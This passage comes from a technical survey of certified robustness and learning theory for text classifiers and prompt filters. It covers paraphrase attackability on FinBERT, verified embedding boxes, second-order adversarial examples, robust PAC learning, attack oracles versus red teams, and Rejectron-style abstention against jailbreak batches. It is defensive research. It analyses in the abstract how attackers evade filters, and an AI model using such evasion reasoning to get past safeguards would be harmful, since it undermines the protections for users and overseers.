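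λ* was typically about 110 times as large as Σ with blended tokens and 30 times as large with paraphrases. Distances follow the square roots, so the target vector could move roughly 11 and 5 times as far as the part of the movement that affects FinBERT's label. This makes the population bounds based on λ* nearly useless for FinBERT, because they reach 100% almost as soon as the budget rises above zero. The bounds based on Σ reach 100% by η ≈ 0.2.

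The index describes very small rewrites. In a check with softer blends of tokens, the linear prediction matched the actual change in score only up to η ≈ 0.03. The closest real paraphrase was at η ≈ 0.25, about eight times as far from its original.

At large budgets, the paraphrase version of the theory predicted that an attacker could flip 97% of the sentences. Testing four real paraphrases per sentence flipped 11% of the sentences, testing 25 flipped 31%, and testing all available paraphrases flipped 39%. Some of the difference comes from incomplete search, and some from the smooth model, which lets the theoretical attacker use, for example, half of one paraphrase's vector minus a third of another's, even though probably no sentence has that vector.

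Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that a failed search implies robustness at a slightly smaller budget if the candidates cover the whole allowed region densely enough. The number of candidates needed grows exponentially with q, and exceeds 10^30 for q = 32 and gaps of a tenth of the region's radius. A search along only the direction that most affects the score needs far fewer candidates, but few real paraphrases lay along that direction.

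Z did much better as a ranking. When only one of two sentences had a flip at the median budget, Z marked that sentence as weaker 91% of the time. Its rank correlation with the distance to the nearest successful paraphrase was 0.58.

These figures probably overstate how well Z works, because the same paraphrases were used to compute and test it. Each paraphrase's effect on FinBERT's score enters the formula for Σ, so the 91% does not measure how well Z predicts the effect of new paraphrases. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also report that every flip needed a larger budget than Z. This nearly follows from the algebra, since any paraphrase that moves the score by γ must lie at proxy distance Z or more, apart from a small correction for the constant added to B. The correlation covers 184 sentences with a flip at some distance, which is hard to reconcile with the 39%. Flips beyond the tested budgets,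 or to a label other than the nearest rival, might explain the difference, but the paper does not discuss this discrepancy.

### Proofs over regions around sentences

Straight-line approximations are unnecessary if a computer can check a whole region of embedding space. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, do this for small filters that recognise one kind of question. On the R-U-A-Robot dataset, the filter has to recognise the many ways of asking whether one is talking to a machine, because some laws require chatbots to disclose that they are machines. On a medical dataset, it has to recognise medical queries so that a chatbot can avoid giving advice.

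The method starts from a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" A program produces variants by misspelling a word, dropping one or changing the tense, or a language model rephrases the sentence. An embedding model turns the original and its variants into vectors. The method then rotates the axes so that the box will fit more tightly, and takes the smallest box that contains all the vectors. Casadio and colleagues call this box a semantic subspace. A verifier, a program that bounds the outputs a network can produce over a region, then tries to prove that the filter gives every point in the box the same label. If the proof succeeds, the filter will recognise any sentence whose vector lands in the box.

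Casadio and colleagues call the difficulty with this approach the embedding gap. A box contains infinitely many points, but almost none is the vector of a sentence. The box may also contain the vector of a sentence with a different meaning. Nobody can list the sentences whose vectors are in a box, because an embedding model can't turn vectors back into text.

To measure the first part of the gap, they generated new variants of the training sentences and counted how many fell inside the regions. The table compares boxes around variants with two simpler choices: a cube of fixed size around each sentence and one large box around nearly all the sentences. A verifier called ERAN produced all the proofs in the table, which are for a filter without special training.

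| Regions | Dataset | Regions proved (%) | New variants inside (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, half-width 0.005 | Robot | 88.67 | 1.95 |
| Cubes, half-width 0.005 | Medical | 97.86 | 0.09 |
| Cubes, half-width 0.05 | Robot | 0.00 | 38.47 |
| Cubes, half-width 0.05 | Medical | 5.00 | 28.49 |
| Boxes around word-level variants | Robot | 1.80 | 47.67 |
| Boxes around rephrased sentences | Medical | 50.09 | 28.74 |
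| One large box | Robot | 0.00 | 50.91 |
| One large box | Medical | 0.00 | 37.13 |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but contain very few variants. On the medical data, 10 of 11,209 new variants fell inside them, so a 98% verification rate would apply to almost no actual text. Boxes shaped by variants do better than cubes of similar volume. A more precise verifier, Marabou, verified 11.69% of the robot boxes and 61.57% of the medical ones. Training the filter on the worst points in the boxes raised these figures to 45.12% and 82.24%.

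The last column of the table counts variants in every box, whether or not the verifier proved it. In later experiments with a stronger mix of rewrites, Casadio and colleagues counted only variants in proved boxes. Their best filters covered 21.65% of the robot variants and 70.6% of the medical ones, nearly the same as the shares of boxes proved, 21.89% and 73.47%. The test variants, as the paper defines them, come from the same sentences and rewriting methods as the boxes, so the coverage figures are weak evidence about wording from other sources.

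Sentences with the wrong meaning, the second part of the gap, can enter when the variants are written. For example, the language model Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. Two people checked a sample of 290 rewrites. One judged that 78% of the language model's versions of robot questions kept the correct label, the other judged that 70% did, and they often disagreed about which ones. If a box is drawn around a rewrite that has lost the original meaning, the verifier will try to prove that sentences in the box get a label that may be wrong for them.

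Casadio and colleagues also looked for sentences of the other class inside proved boxes. They found them in at most 3 of 3,400 boxes for the robot data and in none of 989 for the medical data. "You a chump" landed in a box meant only for questions about being a robot. The proof for that box is still correct, because it concerns the label the filter gives, not the sentence's meaning. The low error rates are encouraging, but they come from rewrites of ordinary sentences in the datasets, whereas an attacker would search for sentences that land in the wrong box.

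The proofs start from the vector and don't cover the embedding model that produces it. According to Casadio and colleagues, the best verifiers can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, but BERT, a small language model by current standards, has about 110 million. They therefore propose placing a small verified filter in front of a large model. The filter can compute the vector of each incoming prompt and check whether it lies in a box covered by a proof.

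### When the measure of meaning is wrong

In principle, an attacker can fool a similarity model as easily as a classifier. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example in which a program correctly classifies "Two men are sitting down" as following from a description of two bearded men sitting side by side. An automated attack changes the sentence to "Two women are standing down", which the program correctly labels a contradiction. But the similarity model rates the new sentence as close to the old one, so the attack counts as a success.

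Morris calls a text that fools the similarity model a second-order adversarial example, whereas a first-order example keeps the meaning and fools the classifier. He searched for second-order examples by replacing at least three words in a text with their antonyms while keeping the similarity score above a threshold. In one film review, "please", "love" and "young" became "displease", "hate" and "old", and the score stayed above the threshold.

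He tested two similarity measures, the Universal Sentence Encoder and BERTScore, on nine combinations of dataset and classifier. He scored each measure from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to measures that admit many first-order examples before they admit second-order ones. The Universal Sentence Encoder did better in all nine cases, with scores between 0.38 and 0.73, while BERTScore's were between 0.29 and 0.59.

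At any given threshold, first-order examples were more than twice as common as second-order ones. Morris takes this as a sign that most attacks reported in the literature expose real faults in classifiers. However, the comparison is rough, because the two attacks used different search methods and the first-order attack could succeed by swapping one word for a synonym, while the second-order attack had to change three words.

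A second-order example is a serious problem for the attackability index because λ* depends only on the ratio between the two movements. In the worked example, the direction with ratio 9 could be a change to technical wording that makes the classifier overreact, or it could be the change from "profit rose" to "profit fell", where the classifier responds correctly and the proxy hardly moves. A and B are the same in both cases, so λ* is too. In the second case, a developer who trained the classifier to reduce λ* would be training it to ignore the word that decides the answer.

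The proxy can also wrongly place a true paraphrase far from the original. The paraphrase then falls outside the budget, and the certificate does not apply to it.

### Changed meanings, and the case for an imperfect proxy

Even a perfect measure of meaning would cover only attacks that preserve meaning. A good embedding should place the crime-novel prompt far from the blunt request for burglary instructions, so a proof about paraphrases of the request does not apply to the novel prompt. Increasing η enough to include the novel prompt would probably also include the harmless question about locksmiths. A filter that had to give the whole region one label could then mislabel one of the two. The boxes are also limited in this way, since they extend only as far as the variants that someone thought to generate.

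Defenders can reply that a measurable proxy still locates weak inputs. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend Z as a screening index, not as a prediction of the exact budget an attacker needs. A team with 10,000 sentences and time to examine 500 could start with those that have the lowest Z. A mistake by the proxy would waste only a few minutes, and a person would notice that "rose" had become "fell". Screening is a reasonable use of the proxy and requires much less of it than a certificate does. The case for screening would be more convincing if Z were tested on paraphrases not used to compute it, preferably written by people trying to beat the classifier.

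Casadio and colleagues point out that the harm from a sentence landing in a verified box by mistake depends on how the box is used. A filter that blocks everything in the box would needlessly refuse a harmless sentence, whereas one that treats everything in the box as safe would let a dangerous sentence through. They therefore verify only the class that a filter is meant to catch, and suggest building boxes around the medical questions with the most serious risks.

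## Learning with an arbitrary set of allowed rewrites

Embeddings and boxes are both attempts to measure how far a rewrite is from the original. One branch of learning theory uses no such measure. It lets U(x), the set of texts an attacker may substitute for the prompt x, be any set. U(x) could be a list of paraphrases that someone wrote by hand. If x is the blunt request for burglary instructions, U(x) could also contain the crime-novel prompt, since a filter should block both. The theory concerns how many labelled prompts a learner needs before its filter has low robust risk, which means that for most new prompts x, the filter is right on every member of U(x).

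The result is a generalisation guarantee, which limits the share of prompts for which some allowed rewrite makes the model fail. Unlike a certificate, it does not identify those prompts.

### A finite number of rewrites

Suppose each prompt has at most K rewrites, counting the prompt itself. The obvious way to learn a filter is robust training, which chooses the filter from some class that fails on the fewest training prompts. A filter fails on a prompt if it misclassifies any of the prompt's rewrites. The number of training prompts needed depends on the VC dimension of the robust problem, which is the largest number of prompts on which the filters in the class can produce every pattern of robust success and failure. Montasser's thesis bounds this dimension with a counting argument that it credits to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour.

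A sample of m prompts expands to at most mK texts. A filter's labels on these texts determine which of the m prompts it handles robustly, so the class produces at most as many patterns of success and failure on the prompts as labellings of the texts. The Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that a class of VC dimension d produces at most (eN/d)^d of the 2^N possible labellings of N texts when N is at least d. For example, the filters that block every text above some length have VC dimension 1 and produce only N + 1 labellings of N texts of different lengths.

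To shatter m prompts in the robust problem, the class needs all 2^m patterns, so 2^m ≤ (emK/d)^d. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

m ≤ d·log₂K + d·log₂(em/d).

The last term grows very slowly with m, so the largest possible m is of the order of d log K. With d = 10 and K = 1,000, it is at most 153. Increasing K to a million raises the limit only to 260. A learner can therefore work with long lists of rewrites, because squaring a list's length only about doubles the number of labelled prompts the learner needs.

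However, the number of possible texts is so large that even its logarithm is large. If an attacker may write any prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, K is 50,000^1000, or about 10^4,699, and its natural logarithm is about 10,800. A task that needs 100,000 labelled prompts without an attacker would then need about a billion. Even if a stricter definition of a rewrite allowed only one in 10^1000 of these texts, log K would still be about 8,500. Robust training would also have to rule out errors on all 10^4,699 texts for every training prompt.

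### A class in which every filter fails

When U(x) is infinite, the bound d log K is infinite too. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) showed that this reflects a real obstacle for any proper learner, meaning one that must choose its filter from the class.

Their counterexample starts with m harmless prompts whose sets of rewrites do not overlap. For each subset of these prompts, they construct a filter that blocks one rewrite of each prompt in the subset and allows every other text. No two filters block the same text. So if some filter blocks both texts in a pair, every other filter allows both, and no filter blocks only one of them. Otherwise, no filter blocks both. In either case the pair cannot receive all four labellings, so the VC dimension is at most 1. Yet each filter blocks a rewrite of exactly the prompts in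 its subset, and each such block counts as a failure in the robust problem. The failures therefore form every possible pattern on the m prompts, and the VC dimension of the robust problem is at least m.

To turn this into a failure of learning, take 300 such prompts and keep only the filters that fail on exactly 100 of them. Suppose that users send only 200 of the 300 prompts, each equally often. One filter in the class is perfect for these users because it fails only on the 100 prompts that nobody sends. The learner sees 100 random examples and can choose a filter that is robust on all of them. But that filter must fail on 100 of the remaining prompts, and the learner cannot tell which of the remaining prompts users send. On average, at least 50 of the failures are on prompts that users send, so the average robust risk is at least 50/200, or one quarter.

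Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for every m into a single class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it has. In ordinary learning, by contrast, choosing the filter in the class that best fits the data always works if the VC dimension is finite.

This obstacle does not arise if the learner may output a filter from outside the class. In the example with 300 prompts, the majority vote of any three different filters has zero robust risk. At most one of the three blocks any given rewrite, so the majority allows everything. The class does not contain this majority vote, because every filter in the class fails on 100 prompts.

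### Learning by vote

Montasser and colleagues proved that voting works in general: every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable for every U. Their proof uses compression. Suppose that one can rebuild a learner's filter from only k of its m training examples, and that the filter is right on every rewrite of all m. The other m − k examples then act as a test set. A filter with robust risk above ε passes this test with probability below (1 − ε)^(m−k). There are m^k ways to choose the k examples, so the probability that any choice gives a bad filter that passes is at most m^k·e^(−ε(m−k)). Setting this equal to δ gives

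robust risk ≤ (k·ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

With k = 20, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 1.9%. The formula for the limit does not include the size of U(x).

To build a filter that compresses this well, the learner runs robust training on small groups of about d examples. For any weighting of the rewrites of the training prompts, some group gives a filter with a weighted error below one third. The learner can therefore use boosting, which gives more weight in each round to the rewrites that earlier filters got wrong. After the last round, at least five ninths of the filters are right on each rewrite of each training prompt. This works even for infinite sets of rewrites, because a finite number of filters can divide rewrites into only a finite number of kinds.

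The learner can then discard all but about d* of the filters and still have the right majority everywhere. Here d* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of filters on which the texts produce every possible combination of verdicts. So k is of the order of d·d*. For linear classifiers d* is close to d, but in general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10. The sample size in this theorem could therefore grow exponentially with d.

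*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proved that a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for any U, provided that some filter in the class has zero robust risk. Ordinary learning needs the same number up to a constant. The factor of 10,800 for 1,000-token prompts therefore applies only to learners that choose a single filter.

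Both papers use bagging, which trains many filters on random parts of the data and takes a majority vote. In their short proof, Hanneke and Shaeiri imagine training one filter on each subset of the m examples. For each example, they check whether the majority vote of the filters trained without it fails on one of its rewrites. They then pick one such rewrite for each of the q examples where this happens.

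Half of all subsets omit a given one of these q examples, and at least half of the filters trained on those subsets are wrong on its chosen rewrite, so at least a quarter of all filters are wrong on it. The average filter is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the chosen rewrites, so at least one filter in 16 is wrong on q/5 or more. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, these filters have at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of error, so a large number of subsets must share such a pattern. A filter is right on every rewrite of the examples it was trained on, so all subsets that share the pattern must omit the same q/5 or more examples. At most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do, which is too few once q exceeds 60d, a contradiction.

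A left-out example has the same distribution as a new one, so the average robust risk is at most 60d/m. With d = 10 and m = 60,000 examples, this bound is 1%. A further step turns the bound on the average into a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ.

Training a filter on all 2^60,000 subsets is impossible, but a random selection of them is enough. Montasser's version needs about d* training runs, which can run in parallel, whereas boosting has to go one round at a time. He also proved that the number cannot fall much further in general. For every d, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that relies on fewer than d* robust training runs has a robust risk above 20% with probability at least one third, even with unlimited data. With d = 20, that means more than two million runs, whereas in ordinary learning a vote of three filters is enough. The bound holds because,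 with fewer than d* filters, there is always some pair of texts that need opposite labels but that each filter classifies the same way, so the learner cannot tell them apart.

Earlier work avoided the exponential sample size by lowering the standard of comparison. *Tolerant* learners, such as those in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025), only have to do as well as the best filter does against a somewhat stronger attacker, for example one with a ball 10% wider. Their sample size still grew with the number of coordinates of the space, and Montasser's theorem removes that dependence as well.

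### Learning with only an attack oracle

Robust training requires knowing U, the set of allowed rewrites. Nobody can list every way of making the same request, but people can often recognise one. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) therefore studies a learner that has no description of U and can only query an attack oracle, which returns a successful attack or confirms that none exists.

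Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, uses an online learner, which takes examples one at a time and updates its filter after each mistake. CycleRobust goes through the training prompts in order and calls the oracle on each one to attack the current filter. Whenever the oracle returns a rewrite, CycleRobust gives it to the online learner as a new example with the original prompt's label. CycleRobust stops after a full pass in which the oracle returns no rewrites.

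The number of updates depends on the Littlestone dimension L of the class. In the game that defines L, an opponent shows the learner one text at a time and reveals the correct label only after the learner answers. L is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force on every learner while some filter in the class still agrees with all the revealed labels. Equivalently, L is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of texts in which every path of "allow" and "block" labels matches some filter in the class.

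Suppose a filter blocks prompts above some length, and the limit can be any whole number of words from 1 to 1,024. The opponent asks about a prompt whose length splits the remaining limits in half, then declares the learner's answer wrong, which rules out half of them. It can do this ten times, so L is 10, although the VC dimension is 1. If the limit can be any whole number, L is infinite and the VC dimension is still 1.

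Every successful attack is a mistake by the online learner. With the best online learner, CycleRobust therefore makes at most L updates if some filter in the class is right on every rewrite. For L = 10 and 5,000 training prompts, it needs at most 11 passes and 55,000 oracle queries. The final filter depends only on the few prompts whose rewrites caused updates, so a compression argument again bounds its robust risk. The required sample size is on the order of (L + log(1/δ))/ε.

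This bound is poor when L is much larger than d. Montasser and colleagues' second algorithm runs CycleRobust on small groups of training prompts and boosts the results, as in the 2019 proof. It needs about d·d*² examples regardless of L, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε. However, it requires a number of questions proportional to L times 2 to the power of about d²d*². Even with d = d* = 3, that exponent is 81 before constants and logarithms. Montasser's bagging theorem reduces the multiplier of L to a polynomial in d and d*.

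The number of questions must depend on L in general, because learning the filters with a length limit takes a number of questions proportional to L, even for a learner that knows exactly how often users send each prompt. If a learner can access U only through an oracle, a class is robustly learnable exactly when L is finite.

Partial knowledge of U can help. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) proves bounds for a learner that knows only that U belongs to a finite family of candidates, and these bounds grow with the logarithm of the family's size. It also defines a version of the Littlestone dimension that takes U into account and equals the best possible mistake bound when U is known.

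### An oracle compared with a red team

The closest thing to an attack oracle for a language model is a red team, a group of people or programs that attack a system before its release. Like the oracle, a red team can easily show a successful jailbreak, but it cannot confirm that no jailbreak exists. If the red team misses an attack, CycleRobust stops too early, and the bound on robust risk no longer follows.

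Montasser and colleagues give two weaker guarantees for attackers that can miss a successful rewrite when one exists. One applies after release, if the developers discover each successful attack, learn its correct label and update the filter with an online learner. Each successful attack is then a mistake by the online learner, so the total is at most L, whoever the attackers are and however they change their methods.

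The other guarantee applies before release and covers only the attacker used in training. The learner keeps updating until one filter withstands a long enough run of attacks on fresh prompts. With L = 10 there are at most 11 filters, so a run of ln(11/0.05)/0.01, or about 540 failed attacks, shows with 95% confidence that this attacker succeeds less than 1% of the time. Training takes at most 5,940 attacks. Experiments are needed to determine how well training against some attacks protects against others.

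### Labelling a whole batch at once

A filter sometimes receives many prompts at once, as when a company screens a day's messages overnight. In *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) let the learner see the whole batch, including the attacker's rewrites, before it labels anything. The learner looks for a filter that meets two conditions. The filter must give each text in the batch the same label as every prompt that text could have come from, and it must correctly label every prompt that each training text could have come from. The first condition ensures that each rewrite gets the same label as its hidden original. The originals are an ordinary random sample, so standard learning theory applies to them.

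With n training examples and n texts in the batch, the error rate is at most (d·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n, which is about 1.5% for d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The method needs a filter that is robust over a larger set, which contains every prompt that shares a rewrite with x. If the allowed rewrites form a distance ball, the larger set is a ball with twice the radius. In 2021 this bound was exponentially better than any bound proven without the batch. The 2026 theorems give a comparable rate for new prompts handled one at a time, and they don't need the larger set. The batch method still has the advantage of also tolerating attacks on the training prompts.

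### Applying the theory to language models

The theorems are about predicting labels, so they can apply to a filter but not to the free text a language model writes. Even for a filter, several of the theorems' conditions are hard to meet.

The proofs about voting assume perfect robust training, meaning that a filter is right on every allowed rewrite of the prompts it was trained on. In practice, developers use adversarial training, which searches for attacks on the current model and trains on those it finds, so it can miss rewrites that the filter gets wrong. Rando and colleagues think automated search works poorly against language models, so adversarial training is probably a poor approximation of perfect robust training for text. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting also helps when robust training is imperfect.

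One way to relax the condition is to ignore rare failures. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) studies a version of robustness in which a filter may be wrong on a small fraction ρ of the perturbations of an input. It constructs classes for which training for complete robustness needs log(1/ρ) times as many examples as training that tolerates the fraction ρ. If ρ is one in a million, that is about 14 times as many. Tolerating rare failures makes sense for accidental variation, such as typing errors, but it offers little protection against someone who searches for the exceptions, because a millionth of 10^4,699 texts is still 10^4,693 texts.

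The class must also be small relative to the data. For common neural networks, the VC dimension is at least roughly the number of weights, so a filter with 100 million weights would need about 600 billion labelled prompts to bring 60d/m down to 1%. Networks often do well with far less data than such bounds require, so the filter may still work, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee about it. The bound on successful attacks after release is also too large to be a useful promise to users. If each weight takes 16 bits, the class has at most 2^(1.6 billion) filters. A learner that always follows the majority of the remaining filters eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so L is at most 1.6 billion.

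The class of linear classifiers on top of a fixed embedding with 768 coordinates is much smaller. Its VC dimension is at most 769, so about 4.6 million labelled prompts would be enough. But a filter this simple is unlikely to be right on every rewrite of nearly every prompt. When no filter in the class is perfect, Hanneke and Shaeiri's general theorem guarantees only a robust risk close to that of the best filter in the class. If the best filter fails on 30% of prompts, the learned filter may too, however much data the learner has.

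The most restrictive condition is that every prompt in U(x) must have the same correct label. In all the sample bounds for voting, a rewrite is scored against the label of the original prompt. If U(x) contains both the safety question about household cleaners and the one about poisoning someone, robust training therefore favours filters that ignore the difference. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term over-robustness for a classifier keeping its prediction when the content has changed enough to require a different one. The usual tests for adversarial examples cannot detect this fault because they only check for predictions that change.

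The 2025 and 2026 results on voting, tolerance and rare failures do not remove this condition. The alternative is to compare the filter with the correct label of the rewrite itself, but Gourdeau and colleagues' impossibility result then rules out guarantees that hold for every distribution. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* recovers some guarantees by assuming that similar inputs have similar probabilities. For certain classes of rules on strings of n bits, these guarantees cover attackers who flip up to about log n bits, so they again depend on a limit on distance.

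A defender could instead choose U(x) so that the condition holds, by including only texts that deserve the same label as x. The set for the blunt request can then include the crime-novel prompt, which is the theory's main attraction for attacks that change meaning. But someone has to decide which texts belong in each set, and the more attacks the sets cover, the more of the filter's classification that person has already done. In the extreme case, U(x) contains every text that deserves the same label as x, so one prompt that should pass and one that should not would be enough to label every possible text. With a less complete U, an attacker can write a prompt that belongs to no U(x), and none of these theorems limits what the filter does with it.

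## Arbitrary inputs with the option to abstain

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker send any input, not just one from a perturbation set. An answer counts as an error if it differs from the correct label of that input. To compensate, the filter may abstain, and it sees a whole batch of unlabelled inputs before deciding which to label.

### Why abstaining is not enough on its own

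If every training prompt is about cooking, the data don't determine whether a filter should block a question about locks. A filter that has to label every prompt could be wrong about every such question. A selective classifier avoids this by combining an ordinary classifier h with a set S of inputs. It gives x the label h(x) if x is in S, and rejects x otherwise. Rejecting a prompt means giving it no label, which is different from blocking it, and a person or a slower system can then decide what to do with it.

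If the developers fix S in advance, an attacker needs only one prompt in S that h labels wrongly. Sending that prompt repeatedly raises the error rate to 100%, even if h mislabels only ten prompts in a million. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the learner choose S after seeing the batch. Ten thousand near-copies of one odd prompt stand out as a group, even if each would look ordinary alone. Waiting for a batch suits overnight screening better than a chatbot that has to reply at once.

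### PQ learning

Let P be the distribution of ordinary prompts, Q the distribution of the attacker's prompts, and f the rule that gives the correct label. The learner receives n labelled prompts from P and n unlabelled prompts from Q. Two quantities measure its performance:

err_Q = Pr over x from Q [h(x) ≠ f(x) and x is in S]

rej_P = Pr over x from P [x is not in S].

A PQ learner keeps err_Q + rej_P below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P, every Q and every f in a given class, once n is large enough. A learner could easily keep err_Q alone at zero by rejecting everything, or rej_P alone at zero by rejecting nothing.

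It may seem odd to count rejections on P when the filter is going to be used on Q. But no useful limit on rejections from Q is possible in general, because Q may consist entirely of prompts unlike anything in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues instead relate the two by

rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q),

where TV is the total variation distance, the smallest share of prompts from P that one would have to replace to obtain Q. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

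### Rejectron

Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a filter h that labels every training prompt correctly. It then searches the class for another filter c that agrees with h on the training prompts but disagrees with it on as much of the batch as possible. Formally, c maximises

(share of the batch in S where c and h differ) − (n + 1) × (share of training prompts where c and h differ).

A single disagreement on the training prompts lowers the score by (n + 1)/n, more than the first term can add, so c has to match h on all of them. If the best c scores above ε, Rejectron removes from S every prompt on which c and h differ, then searches again. It stops when no c scores above ε.

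Rejectron can do this search with only ordinary training on an artificial dataset. The dataset contains n + 1 copies of each training prompt with its label from h, and one copy of each batch prompt still in S with the opposite of h's label. The best c is the filter that makes the fewest errors on this dataset.

Suppose each filter blocks prompts whose length lies in some interval and allows the rest. The class of such filters has VC dimension 2. In the training data, prompts of 50 to 80 words should be blocked, and prompts of fewer than 50 words or at least 100 words should be allowed. The data don't determine whether to block prompts of 81 to 99 words, and h happens to block those of 50 to 90 words. The batch has 1,000 prompts: 300 have 85 words, 100 have 95 words, and the other 600 have lengths for which the training data determine the correct decision. Let ε be 0.05.

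In the first round, the filter that blocks prompts of 50 to 80 words disagrees with h on the 300 prompts, so Rejectron rejects all lengths from 81 to 90. In the second, the filter that blocks prompts of 50 to 99 words disagrees with h on the other 100, so Rejectron rejects lengths from 91 to 99. No disagreement is left, so it stops. If the attacker had sent only 30 prompts of 95 words, Rejectron would have stopped after the first round, because 30 is less than 5% of the batch, and h would then have allowed all 30, perhaps wrongly.

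The limit on errors holds because the correct rule f is one of the candidates. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the batch within S, f would score above ε, and Rejectron would not have stopped. This is true for any batch, even one written by an attacker who knows h and the algorithm.

The proof bounds rejections using the fact that Rejectron never rejects a training prompt. Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and S depends only on h and that many filters. With so few filters, S is unlikely to contain all n training prompts and still miss much of P. Up to logarithmic factors, rej_P is at most on the order of d/(nε), where d is the VC dimension. A smaller ε therefore lowers the bound on errors but raises the bound on rejections, and the two are equal at about √(d/n).

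### The cost of an arbitrary Q

The exact theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, err_Q ≤ 2ε* and rej_P ≤ ε*, where

ε* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, d = 2 and n = 20,000 give √(d/n) = 0.01. Ordinary learning, with test prompts from P, has an error rate of about d/n, or 0.0001. With constants and logarithms included and δ = 0.05, ε* is about 0.094, so the theorem allows errors on 19% of Q and rejections of 9.4% of P. Reducing ε* to 0.01 takes about 2.5 million labelled prompts and as many unlabelled ones.

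Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square root is unavoidable for some classes, even with unlimited unlabelled prompts. An example shows where it comes from. Suppose 200 rare prompts each make up 1/20,000 of ordinary traffic, the attacker sends only these 200, and a filter should block two of them. In a sample of 20,000 ordinary prompts, about 74 of the 200 never appear. Rejecting those 74 means rejecting 0.37% of P. Allowing all 74 lets through 0.74 bad prompts on average, or 0.37% of Q. Both error rates are about a third of √(d/n).

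A different way of counting avoids the square root. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge 1 for each error and a fixed amount α for each abstention, both counted on Q. Their method chooses the abstentions that minimise the worst possible cost over all filters that fit the training data. The expected cost per prompt is at most

α·TV(P, Q) + 2d·log₂(3n)/n.

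For d = 2 and n = 20,000, the second term is about 0.003. Kalai and Kanade also explain why a learner should not abstain on every prompt whose label the training data don't determine. If any single prompt could be an exception to the rule, the data don't determine the label of any unseen prompt, so the learner would abstain on all of them even when Q equals P.

### Handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwriting. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters and built two test sets of 48,000 images. Half of each set was ordinary lowercase letters. The rest of the first set came from an attacker who found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing one pixel by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. Capital letters made up the rest of the second set.

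The experiment used a single round of URejectron, a variant that ignores the training labels. The full version looks for two filters that agree on the training inputs but disagree on much of the batch, and rejects the inputs on which they differ. It can handle more than two labels, but it needs a more powerful training method and may reject more than necessary. The single round consisted of training a model to distinguish training images from test images and rejecting those it scored as most typical of the test set. With a suitable threshold, both the error rate on the test set and the rejection rate on ordinary letters were low.

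For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, which decides what to reject without seeing the test set. It rejected 21.08% of ordinary letters and 45.89% of the set with capitals, where its error rate was 0.81%. On the attacker's set, its error rate was 76.78%. Half the images in that set are ordinary letters, on which SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.02%, so 76.78% is too high for the whole set and may be the error rate on the attacker's half alone.

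The comparison supports the argument about repeated errors, but an attack that copies eight images 3,000 times each is about as easy to detect as an attack can be. An attacker with a language model could word every prompt differently.

### Applying PQ learning to prompts

The theorem covers attacks that change meaning. If f labels the safety question about household cleaners "allow" and the question about poisoning someone "block", a filter that gives the same labels makes no error on either. Abstention also avoids the impossibility proof of Gourdeau and colleagues, because a selective classifier can abstain on any string where the two digits that always matched in training are different.

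The guarantee requires that one fixed rule determines every correct answer and belongs to a class with a small enough VC dimension. For linear filters on an embedding with 768 coordinates, reducing ε* to 0.01 takes about 1.3 billion labelled prompts. Since people disagree about what is harmful, probably no filter in the class matches every label. Goldwasser and colleagues study the case where the best filter has an error rate of η on both distributions. For some classes, no learner can then keep the expected sum of errors and rejections below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%. With the same η, Rejectron's guarantee allows errors on up to 30% of Q and rejections of up to 57% of P, even with unlimited data.

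The guarantee also allows the filter to reject every unfamiliar prompt, including harmless ones. If 5% of the batch is jailbreaks and the rest is ordinary traffic, the total variation distance between P and Q is at most 0.05, so the filter rejects at most 5 percentage points more of Q than of P. If the service opens in Brazil and half the prompts are in Portuguese, that limit becomes 50 percentage points, and the filter may reject all of the Portuguese prompts.

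A more serious weakness for security is that err_Q is a share of the whole batch. If jailbreaks make up 1% of the batch and the theorem allows errors on 2%, every jailbreak may succeed. Developers could run Rejectron separately on each account's prompts so that ordinary traffic doesn't dilute the attack. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, the best achievable limit for a batch of m prompts is on the order of √(d/m) or worse. With d = 2 and 200 prompts from one account, that is about 10%, ignoring constants, and an attacker may need only one success.

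### Faster algorithms and weaker promises

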